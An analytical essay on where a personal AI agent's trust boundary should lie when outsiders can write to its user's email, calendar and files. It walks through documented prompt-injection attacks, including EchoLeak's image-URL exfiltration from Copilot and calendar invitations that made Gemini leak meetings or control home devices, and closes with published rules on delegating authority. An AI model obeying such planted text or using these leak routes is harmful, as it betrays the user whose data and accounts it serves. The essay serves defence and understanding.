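# Where an AI agent's trust boundary lies when other people can write to its user's data

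## Why is a user's own data not all the user's own words?

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads its user's accounts and acts in them by answering mail, moving appointments and buying things. Suppose a user asks one to "sort out my week". The agent opens the calendar and finds two meetings on Tuesday at ten, one of them an invitation from someone outside the user's company. It searches the inbox for messages about both, follows a link to a shared planning document, checks the user's notes for standing preferences and looks up a colleague in the contacts. It also goes through recent orders, because a delivery needs someone at home on Wednesday, and loads what it saved about the user in earlier sessions.

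All of that sits in the user's accounts, and the user has every right to read it, but the user wrote little of it. The notes are the user's own, as are some of the email replies, but colleagues, shops, event organisers and strangers wrote most of the rest. Any of them could have written something meant for the agent rather than the user. An agent therefore needs a trust boundary, a line between the inputs that may direct or determine its actions and the inputs that may not. The edge of the user's account is a poor place for that line because outsiders can write inside it.

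Agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and opened them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). ChatGPT Enterprise customers get Dots by default, under the terms in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Muse has also reached Britain and Japan. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping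 as we know it?* (2026) covered both British launches for advertisers, and 小林's *【試して分かった】「AIエージェント」とは何か？* (2026) showed Japanese readers how to link Muse with Gmail and protect themselves from planted instructions.

The number of accounts does not show how many people have connected an inbox or a payment card, and many people were reluctant to let an AI shop for them. In a YouGov survey from before either product launched, 56% of Americans would not allow it at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Dots do require the user to approve each purchase, as Keverenge noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

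### Owners and writers

Ownership and authorship come apart differently for each kind of data that "sort out my week" touches.

| Data | Who owns it | Who can write to it | Fields an outsider controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The user | Anyone who has the address | Subject, body, attachments, and the display name beside the sender's address |
| Calendar invitation | The organiser; the user holds a copy | The organiser, who may be anyone able to send the user an invitation | Title, description, location, time, guest list |
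| Shared document | Whoever created it, often someone else | Everyone with editing or commenting rights, sometimes anyone with the link | Text, comments, suggested edits, file name |
| Own notes | The user | The user, and any app with permission to save there | None directly, but any passage the user pasted in from elsewhere |
| Order history | The user as customer; the shop keeps the record | The shop and, on a marketplace, its sellers | Product titles, seller names, messages from sellers |
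| Contacts | The user | The user, and software that adds people from incoming mail | Names and details that arrived with a message or a contact card |
| Agent memory | The user, in the provider's storage | The agent | Anything the agent saved from text that an outsider wrote |

The email row follows *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which classifies each field of a message separately. It counts the message identifier and sender field as trusted because the mail service generates them, and the subject and body as untrusted because the sender writes them. The sender field deserves slightly less trust than this suggests. The address is only as reliable as the mail service's check of it, and the sender chooses the display name, which is often all that a mail program shows. The other rows describe how such services ordinarily work,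 but this varies with their settings. For example, a calendar may accept invitations from anyone or only from known senders.

Most of the last column is attacker-writable data, meaning data that someone hostile to the user can create or change, even if it sits in the user's account. The notes and the agent's memory are harder to classify. Strangers can't write to either directly, but their text can end up there when the user pastes it or the agent saves it, and it then looks like the user's own.

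Product design can also reduce or increase how much of other people's writing an agent reads. Muse users can give their agent its own email address and forward it chosen messages instead of sharing the whole inbox, as Bell explained in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026). The agent then sees less, though the forwarded messages are still someone else's words. According to Keverenge, OpenAI plans to give Dots addresses too, so that a user can copy a Dot into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. The Dot would then read text from everyone on the thread, only one of whom is its user.

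### One stream of text

A person reading the same inbox would rarely mistake a stranger's email for their own intentions. A language model might, because of how the agent handles the request. Choi and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the agent keeps a running record called its context. The context begins with a system prompt, where the developer describes the available tools and how the agent should behave. The agent adds the user's request and sends the whole record to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured output that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a search of the mailbox for "Tuesday". The agent runs the tool, appends the result to the record and sends everything to the model again, until the model produces an answer. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at one time. After half a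 dozen tool calls for the request "sort out my week", the context may hold four words from the user and several thousand from other people.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. A stranger's message and the user's request are made of the same kind of tokens. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, illustrates this with one email in an otherwise ordinary inbox. The agent labels and brackets the parts, so a message arrives with its sender, subject and body marked off. But those marks are also tokens in the sequence, and the model has to infer from them where one part stops and the next begins.

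In older software, a well-written program can send a database a command and a customer's name by separate routes, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Choi and colleagues say the root problem is that an agent's context has no such enforced boundary. Training can teach a model to give the user's turn more weight than a tool's result, which makes confusion rarer, but this is a learned tendency that no other part of the system enforces.

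An attacker can plant text in data an agent will read, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. This is called indirect prompt injection, a name that comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). People already knew of prompt injection in 2022, but in that version the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to a system could steer it by leaving text where the system would later read it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4 for the purpose. In one case, text on a web page changed the model's behaviour even though human visitors could not see the text.

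Greshake and colleagues argued that once a model acts on what it retrieves, processing a document comes close to running a stranger's program. They also sorted the ways an attacker's text can reach the model. It can sit on a web page until a search retrieves it, or the attacker can trick users into pasting it in themselves. Email is the most direct route, since the attacker sends the text to a mailbox that an assistant reads. For email assistants, they predicted theft of personal data, attacks that outlast a session because the agent copies the planted text into its memory, and text that spreads between mailboxes because the same program reads and sends mail. In early 2023 much of this was a forecast about products that barely existed. Researchers have since carried out such attacks on commercial assistants.

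### The deputy and the two properties

This kind of failure is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named a file in that directory that held the computer's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep track of whose permission it was using for what.

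An agent with access to mail and money is a deputy in the same position. A stranger who emails the user cannot log in as the user, open their files or spend their money, but the agent can. Hardy's remedy was to have callers pass the permission along with the file name. The compiler would then try to open the debugging file with only the user's permission, and fail. This remedy only partly carries over to agents. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, from a caller it could identify. An agent may decide whom to email or what to pay based on a dozen passages, each by a different writer, with no record of which one was decisive.

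The other old idea is the distinction between confidentiality and integrity, which people tend to confuse when they call data "secure". Data has confidentiality if only the right people can read it, and integrity if no unauthorised party has written or changed it. Formal work on computer security in the early 1970s had concentrated on keeping secrets. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report treated integrity separately, with rules that roughly mirrored those for secrecy. A program must not read data above its clearance if secrets are to be protected, while Biba's strict integrity policy forbids it to read data below its own grade, because poor input may corrupt whatever it does next.

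The user may read the mail in the inbox, and the agent works for the user, so the agent may read it too. That settles confidentiality, at least for reading, but not integrity, which depends on who wrote the mail. An agent can pass every access check on every file it opens without knowing whose words it has read. Biba's strict rule would forbid "sort out my week", because the agent cannot do the job without reading strangers' mail. His looser policy lets a program read low-integrity data, but then lowers the program to that level and bars it from altering anything above it. Under that policy, an agent that had read the inbox could no longer pay a bill.

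A lapse in integrity can also break confidentiality. If planted text leads the agent to send a private file to an outsider, the leak can't be undone, even though every individual read was proper. The slides from UT Austin, which take the framing from the software developer Simon Willison, give three conditions for such a leak: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, but a personal agent is useful because it has all three. In setting out what capable agents need, Meta lists private data, tools that the agent can call on its own, and sources "authored by unknown parties", with inbound email as the first example. To handle a request like "Sort out my week", the agent has to read the outsider's invitation and the user's private calendar. It also has to send a reply, which makes email a state-changing tool, one that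 alters something outside the agent or sends data out.

### Authority and reliability

The agent can't carry out the request if it ignores everything outsiders write, although that would be the simplest safe policy. If the dentist's office emails to move Thursday's appointment to Friday, the agent should move it. To use such a message without acting on the sender's behalf, the agent has to ask two questions that are easy to confuse.

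Authority is the right to tell the agent what to do. A party who has it is a principal, here mainly the user, and AI laboratories publish rules on who else may count. Reliability is a separate matter of how far a statement can be believed, whoever has authority. Suppose the user says that Friday's flight leaves at nine, but the airline's confirmation lists 7:40. The airline is very probably right, even though only the user has authority over the agent. A sensible agent plans the morning around 7:40. If the same confirmation also contained an instruction to book a particular hotel, the accurate departure time would not give the airline authority to issue it.

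Choi and colleagues provide evidence that the two questions come apart in practice. Write I for the instructions in an agent's context, T for the data that the tools themselves generate, such as sender fields, U for the data that outsiders control, and A for the attacker's text, which always enters as part of U. In the familiar attack the model behaves almost as if A belonged to I:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

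In the attack that they introduce, which they call agent data injection, it behaves almost as if A belonged to T:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the second case, the agent carries on with the user's task without taking orders from the attacker, but it relies on a false record. For instance, it may believe that part of one person's email is a separate message from somebody the user knows. When the researchers tested agents behind the best available defences, attacks of the first kind succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time and attacks of the second kind up to 50.0%. The higher figure is the worst of several results, and the researchers assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent stores its data. The gap still suggests that the defences stopped agents from following an attacker's orders but did little to stop them from relying on false records.

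A record can also be unreliable without being forged. A message can come from the address it shows, have every field in order, and be read correctly by the model, yet still be false. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay a plumber's bill. The user has authorized the payment, but the agent still has to get the account number from somewhere, most likely an email. If a thief controls the plumber's mailbox, the agent will send the thief the money even though it followed only the user's instructions.

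## What has happened to agents that read inboxes, calendars and shared files?

In the best-documented attacks on agents, the attacker needed little more than the victim's email address, whereas a thief who wants to redirect the plumber's payment must first break into the plumber's mailbox. Researchers carried out these attacks and reported them to the vendors, which then changed their products. Criminals have also begun to plant text for AI systems to read, but there is much less evidence of what they have achieved.

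### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the employees whose mailboxes it reads. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that a single email from any address could make Copilot leak internal data. The vulnerability is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

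The attack was called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but it did require them to ask Copilot an ordinary question. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume only that the employee sometimes asks Copilot to summarise recent emails or find information about a project. To answer, Copilot searches material the employee can open and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. Aim Labs wrote its email so that this search would return it for questions on many workplace topics.

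Once the email was in the context, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information there and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The leak could include the chat history, any files or messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the organisation's name. Copilot also didn't cite the email as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

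The attack got past a classifier meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the model, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could load from. Ravia argues that the underlying failure was that text from outside the organisation could direct what the model did with data from inside it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is in effect the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, with Copilot as the deputy.

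Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. It therefore seemed to lack one of the three conditions for a leak, a way to communicate with the outside. The image provided one, because displaying an answer could send data out. Removing an agent's state-changing tools is therefore not enough to prevent a leak if the program that displays its answers will contact outside servers.

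Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said that no customers had been affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. Stripping links blocks one way for data to leak out. Keeping outsiders' mail away from Copilot restores the trust boundary, but then Copilot can't answer questions about that mail.

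### Calendar invitations to Gemini

EchoLeak used planted text to steal data, and Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such text could also make an assistant take actions, some of which affected physical objects. They attacked three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The attacker could plant text in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or a file shared through Google Docs.

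The user's settings determine whether an invitation appears in the calendar automatically, and the researchers expect most people to keep the default. They also note that limiting invitations to known senders would not block those from a spouse, boss or colleague.

The user asked Gemini about the week's events. In many of the demonstrations, Gemini did nothing unusual until the user sent another ordinary message, such as a thank-you. It then deleted an appointment, opened the windows of the user's apartment, switched on the boiler or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. In another test, it sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website. The researchers ran all of these tests on their own accounts.

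They sorted 14 scenarios into five threat classes and rated the risk of each.

| Threat class | What the planted text changes | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's replies within one session | Phishing (very high), abusive content (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The information Gemini saves between sessions | Disinformation (low) |
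| Tool misuse | What Gemini does in the service it is reading | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | What Gemini does in another connected service | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Which other apps Gemini opens on an Android device | Video streaming, theft of emails and a self-spreading worm (all critical), theft of meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

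Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which are higher when an attack needs less equipment, expertise, inside knowledge, preparation and user involvement, and when there are more opportunities to carry it out. For a typical attack in the paper, the researchers' description gives:

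likelihood = (equipment 3 + expertise 2 + opportunity 3 + knowledge 2 + preparation 3 + user involvement 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one. The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but its list has ten out of 14, or 71%. Three of the 14 are less well supported than the rest. Nassi and colleagues rely on someone else's earlier demonstration for disinformation, and they describe phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

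Google had tried to prevent one part of Gemini from taking over another. Separate agents handled the calendar and the home devices, each with a private context, and only a coordinating model could start them. But the design required the calendar agent to pass its results, including the invitation's title, to the coordinating model. The stranger's text therefore reached the one component that could start all the others.

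The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google responded by using confirmations more widely before sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly and using classifiers to detect planted instructions. It then reran the original attacks and variations of them to check that the defences held. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against the live product.

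Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they proposed would reduce the likelihood score to about 1.2, or "unlikely", and leave no risk above medium. They assumed, without testing this, that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation.

### Private meetings in a new event

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published another attack on Gemini through the calendar. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that the attacker could write an event's description and invite the user to the event. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised their meetings, including private ones, in the description of a new event and gave the user a harmless reply. The attacker could open the new event and read the summary.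 According to Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, many companies' calendar settings make such an event visible to its participants.

Google was using a separate model to detect malicious text, but it missed this case because the text looked harmless. Miggo described the text as plausible as a user's request. A busy person might well want a summary of the week's meetings saved as a calendar entry, and the same words would have been a legitimate instruction from the user. The decisive fact here was who had written the text, and a detector given only the words had little evidence of that.

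The calendar's privacy settings failed as well. They controlled which people could open an event, but not what Gemini could copy from one event to another. Gemini had permission to read the user's private meetings and to create events. It used both permissions as designed, and together they exposed the private meetings to a stranger. By then, Google had introduced confirmations for risky operations, but creating an event in the user's own calendar apparently didn't require one.

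Google confirmed the vulnerability and addressed it, though SecurityWeek doesn't describe the change. Miggo got past Google's defences with plain language, which suggests that better defences may raise an attacker's costs less than Nassi and colleagues assumed. The result doesn't refute their estimate that such defences would make attacks much more expensive, because Google's were not the exact set they had assessed.

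### Shared files

An attacker with editing rights to a shared document can change it after the user has read it and decided that it is safe, but can't change an email once it has arrived.

The evidence for attacks through shared files is weaker than for attacks through email and calendars. Nassi and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker shares a Google Docs file whose name contains the planted text. When the user asks Gemini about recent documents, the documents agent reads the name and passes the text to the coordinating model, just as would happen with an invitation's title. The paper's summary table lists Google Docs as the route for abusive content, spam, phishing and disinformation, but according to the body of the paper, all the demonstrations of short-term poisoning used calendar titles. The trust boundary is the same for files and calendars, and Google's changes applied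 to Gemini as a whole, but the paper does not describe a successful attack through a shared file in detail.

People also ask about their recent documents less often than about their meetings. On the researchers' scale, that lowers the user involvement score from 2 to 1 and the average from 2.5 to about 2.3, which changes the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely". The risk ratings of those four scenarios would stay the same.

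Copilot was also exposed through files, because it searched the organisation's shared storage as well as the mailbox. Reddy and Gujral assume the attacker can send either emails or documents. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack with an email.

### Attacks in use

By July 2025, criminals were sending ordinary-looking emails that contained malicious prompts, according to Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), which described them as attacks on AI assistants. But in most of the cases that security companies have since described, the target was an AI system that screens mail, not an agent that works for the recipient. One email from September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden instructions to classify it as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial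 prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in use was still intended to fool security tools. If such an attempt succeeds, a phishing email reaches the inbox, but the attacker still has to deceive whoever reads it.

Hidden text is not always evidence of prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters of a type known from prompt injection research. The attacker had inserted them into words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words. The characters contained no instructions for an AI.

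Two reports from October 2026 concern assistants and agents. On 7 October, Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails aimed at both a person and that person's AI assistant, which Mascellino (2026) covered in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. Its password-protected attachment, aimed at the person, led to malware or a page for stealing passwords. Hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, which might persuade someone who had overlooked the email to open it. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email was meant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to the assistant's summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

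In both of Barracuda's examples, the assistant only has to write a misleading summary, and the harm comes when a person acts on it. The campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October tried to get an agent to act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to financial controllers with invoices for about $88,000. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company, made up an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The emails combined this ordinary invoice fraud with a new element, an invisible instruction for an agent to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company.

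The request was modest compared with what researchers had demonstrated. It didn't involve paying anyone or revealing any data. The message would have stayed inside the company, so a rule against sending mail to outsiders would not have stopped it. But forwarding the invoice could have put it in front of someone whose job was to process invoices. It would also have come from the financial controller, making a false bill more believable than one from a stranger.

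No agent is publicly known to have obeyed the hidden instructions in either campaign. When Sublime tested several models on its example, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. These results cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show what an agent with permission to forward mail would have done.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. In the EchoLeak and Miggo demonstrations, the assistant concealed what had happened, so a real victim might have noticed nothing. Reports may also overstate the threat, because Barracuda and Sublime sell protection against such emails and have a commercial reason to publicise them. The October campaigns show that criminals now consider agents worth targeting, but they don't show that the attempts are profitable.

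### A genuine request

In the researchers' cases, the planted text arrived normally, as an email, an invitation or a shared file. The agent read it in the user's own account because the user had asked a legitimate question. Nobody stole a password or broke into the account. The usual advice to users therefore does little to help. Asking about next week's meetings isn't careless, and Ravia knew of no user behaviour or administrator's setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

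In a different attack from July 2026, the request itself was false. Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*. The other extension faked a click, and Claude's extension didn't check that the click was real. The remedy is to verify that the request came from the user. That check would not have stopped the email and calendar attacks, because the user really had made those requests.

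The attacks also had no common route out for data that a vendor could close permanently. Data left through an image in an answer, a web page opened on a phone and a new calendar event, while the fraudulent invoice was meant to stay inside the company. People also use images, web pages, calendar events and invoices for ordinary work. In every attack, though, the agent let a stranger's words add a task to the one its user had set.

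## Whose words may an agent treat as instructions?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules under which an agent shouldn't take on a task just because a stranger's email tells it to. Both companies train their models to behave as the rules describe, but admit that the models don't yet fully match that description. The rules are therefore evidence of where the developers want the trust boundary to be, which may differ from where an attacker finds it.

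### The published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, operators (who build products on Anthropic's platform) and users. An agent should still consider other people's interests, even though they can't give it orders. For example, it shouldn't cheat a plumber whose bill it is paying.

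Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user. The dentist's request to move Thursday's appointment is therefore a fact about what the dentist wants. The agent moves the appointment because the user asked it to sort out the week, and the dentist's request is a good reason to do so.

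OpenAI (2025) ranked every instruction by level of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Root rules; OpenAI can also change them by system message |
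| Developer | The Spec's defaults at this level and messages from whoever built the application | Any higher level; developers can change the defaults |
| User | The Spec's defaults at this level and the user's messages | Any higher level; users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | Not applicable, unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them |

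To decide which instructions apply, the model first treats everything in the Spec and all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages as candidates. Each candidate has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then discards candidates that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, that a later instruction at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes. An email that the agent fetches with a tool is not a candidate, however forcefully its sender words it, unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the email.

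The two companies put the boundary in much the same place, but OpenAI relies more on ranks and Anthropic more on judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, and that firm commitments make sense when people would otherwise have a reason to try manipulating it. Instructions planted in a user's data are a good example.

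### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published the current Spec on 29 October 2026. It has five values, and the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, is now in the section on faithfulness to human intent (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so emails, attachments and tool outputs should still start with no authority. OpenAI also repeated its admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

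Some of the other changes also affect agents that read mail. OpenAI used to treat third-party manipulation as one way a model could come to pursue the wrong goal, and now lists it as a separate source of risk. It has barred the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that isn't allowed to pay a new supplier can't have another program do it either. The principle that the model should control and communicate side effects has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets that move, although he consulted an AI model whose assessment was that it made no practical difference.

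The new Spec also has several pages on context, which includes memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes the main principles. The model shouldn't use context merely because it is available, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

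OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasizes intent because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. This creates a difficulty for a personal agent, which infers what the user wants partly from an inbox written mostly by other people. The rule on inferred preferences protects users who have given an explicit instruction, but it does less for those who have left something open, because the inference then has no instruction to contradict.

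### Three kinds of request

A delegation is a request that leaves the agent to read a value or an action from other data. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave open. In a fully specified request, the user gives both the action and its details. In a parameter-open request, the user names the action but the agent reads the details from other content. In an action-open request, the user names no action and asks the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contains.

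Suppose John has booked a holiday cottage for a group of friends. He emails the user, asking them to send £120 to an account number he gives and to tell the cottage's owner when they will arrive. The user could make any of the three kinds of request to the agent about this email.

| Kind of request | What the user tells the agent | What the agent takes from the email | What a false email could change without contradicting the user |
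|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Pay £120 to John's saved account" | Nothing it needs for the payment | Nothing |
| Parameter-open | "Pay John what he asks for in his email" | The amount and the account number | How much the agent pays, and to whom |
| Action-open | "Do what John's email asks" | Both tasks and all their details | Which tasks the agent carries out, as well as the details |

Planted text can still mislead an agent that reads the email while carrying out the fully specified request. But if the agent then pays someone else, the payment contradicts what the user said, and a separate check could catch it. With the parameter-open request, a payment to a thief's account looks like what the user asked for. The account number is a sensitive parameter, an input that could cause harm if an attacker chose its value. With the action-open request, even an extra task looks like part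 of what the user wanted.

AutoDojo is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that generates its own attacks. A language model drafts the planted text and revises it based only on whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The same text has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would ask. Ma and colleagues ran it on ten defences and five models, and found that attacks succeeded much more often on action-open requests than on the other two kinds. They point out that defences which restrict an agent's actions need a clear statement of what the user intended, which an action-open request doesn't provide.

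The lower rate for parameter-open requests doesn't make them safe. Choi and colleagues' attacks with false records needed only a wrong value where the agent would use it, and the same kind of attack could cause the plumber's bill to be paid incorrectly. Users also can't be expected to specify everything. As Ma and colleagues note, people normally delegate the details, which is much of the reason for having an agent.

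A user who says "sort out my week" leaves the choice of actions to the agent, while one who says "do what John's email asks" leaves it to John. The agent can do the first job while treating every email as information. If it confuses the two requests, it will treat a vague request as permission for anyone whose email is in the inbox to decide what it should do.

An agent could ask the user whenever a request is unclear, and both companies encourage this in some circumstances. But asking interrupts the user and can also create a security risk. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues, *ASPI*, which found that agents became much more susceptible to planted instructions when they were trying to resolve an ambiguity. Asking before reading the outsider's text would be safer, although the agent often can't know what is unclear until it has read that text.

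### What "do what John's email asks" transfers

OpenAI's rule lets a user delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none, so John's words now have some authority. But the user hasn't said whether that authority goes to John or to a single email, which actions it covers, or when it ends.

If the user's authority went to John himself, his next email would carry it too, as would a message from anyone who broke into his mailbox. The user pointed to one email, probably after reading it, so it is safer to assume that they adopted John's requests in that email as their own. The email may also include a quoted message from someone else, or a link to a document with "the full list". If the agent treated the linked document's contents as instructions too, John would have passed the user's authority to everyone who can edit it. Agency law generally stops human agents from delegating their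 powers without the principal's consent, and the same default suits software. The agent can use the linked document to find the cottage's address, but it should check with the user before taking on new tasks from it.

The ranking limits what the user can delegate. Users can't hand over more authority than they have, so nothing John writes can override the developer's rules or OpenAI's. An instruction also fails if it conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranked one, even if it fits that instruction's wording. If John also asked for the user's tax return, "do what John's email asks" would literally cover it, but the user was evidently thinking about a holiday. Askell and colleagues similarly tell Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that the user wouldn't think to state.

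Implied intent helps an agent judge an absurd extra request, but it is a poor guide to a plausible one, such as a new account number in an email about paying for a cottage. KIberblick describes a similar example from the new Spec, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask the user first if the bank details have changed. Its permission to pay a bill doesn't extend to sending the money somewhere new. By the same reasoning, John could set a sensible amount but couldn't introduce an account the user has never paid.

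Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill example is more useful, but it doesn't cover the first time the user pays John, when there are no old details to compare. Asking the user is probably right there too, since a question takes little time and the payment may be impossible to recover.

When a user tells an agent to "do what John's email asks," the email shouldn't get all of the user's authority. If it did, John could write that the agent needn't worry about side effects, and the agent would have to accept that. An email should be able to describe a task but not waive a protection, because people who give such an instruction don't mean to give up safeguards they haven't mentioned.

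The delegation should end when the task does. Under the new Spec, the model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When John writes again next week, the agent should treat his email only as information. For a shared document, the delegation should also cover only the version that existed when the user made the request. An editor can change the document before the agent acts, and the agent can reasonably assume only that the user approved the earlier version.

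### Standing instructions, shared files and pasted text

Some users do want to give lasting permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as always-on agents whose users set goals and define what the agents may do on their own. An instruction such as "pay my landlord's invoices" has the user's full authority, but the user wrote it before the invoices existed. Anyone who can send a convincing invoice can trigger a payment, perhaps while the user is asleep. The instruction can also go out of date, for example if the user moves house. The Spec lists staleness among the risks the model should weigh before relying on stored context.

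A new instruction may also appear to conflict with a standing one. Suppose the user once wrote "ask me before any payment" and now says "do what John's email asks", and the email requests a payment. The agent can follow both instructions by preparing the payment and asking the user before making it. In OpenAI's ranking, the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level wins, but these two needn't conflict. If the agent took the new request as cancelling the old one, the sender of an email could bypass a safeguard that the user had set up for such emails.

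Some standing instructions are in files that other people can edit. Coding agents commonly read an instruction file in a project's folder, with directions such as which tests to run. A personal agent might similarly follow a family's shared document about booking trips. Whoever tells the agent to follow such a file delegates authority to everyone who can edit it, including people who gain access later. A project downloaded from the internet may come with a stranger's instruction file. The file's purpose suggests limiting its authority to how the agent works on that project. A line about the user's mailbox or bank account would fall outside that limit, even if a trusted colleague wrote it.

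Under OpenAI's rule, the file's authority also depends on how it reaches the model. If the agent opens the file with a tool, the text has no authority unless someone delegates it. If the software copies the same text, unquoted, into a developer or user message, the text takes on that message's level of authority. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users type and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A message's role therefore records how the text arrived and is only a rough guide to who wrote it.

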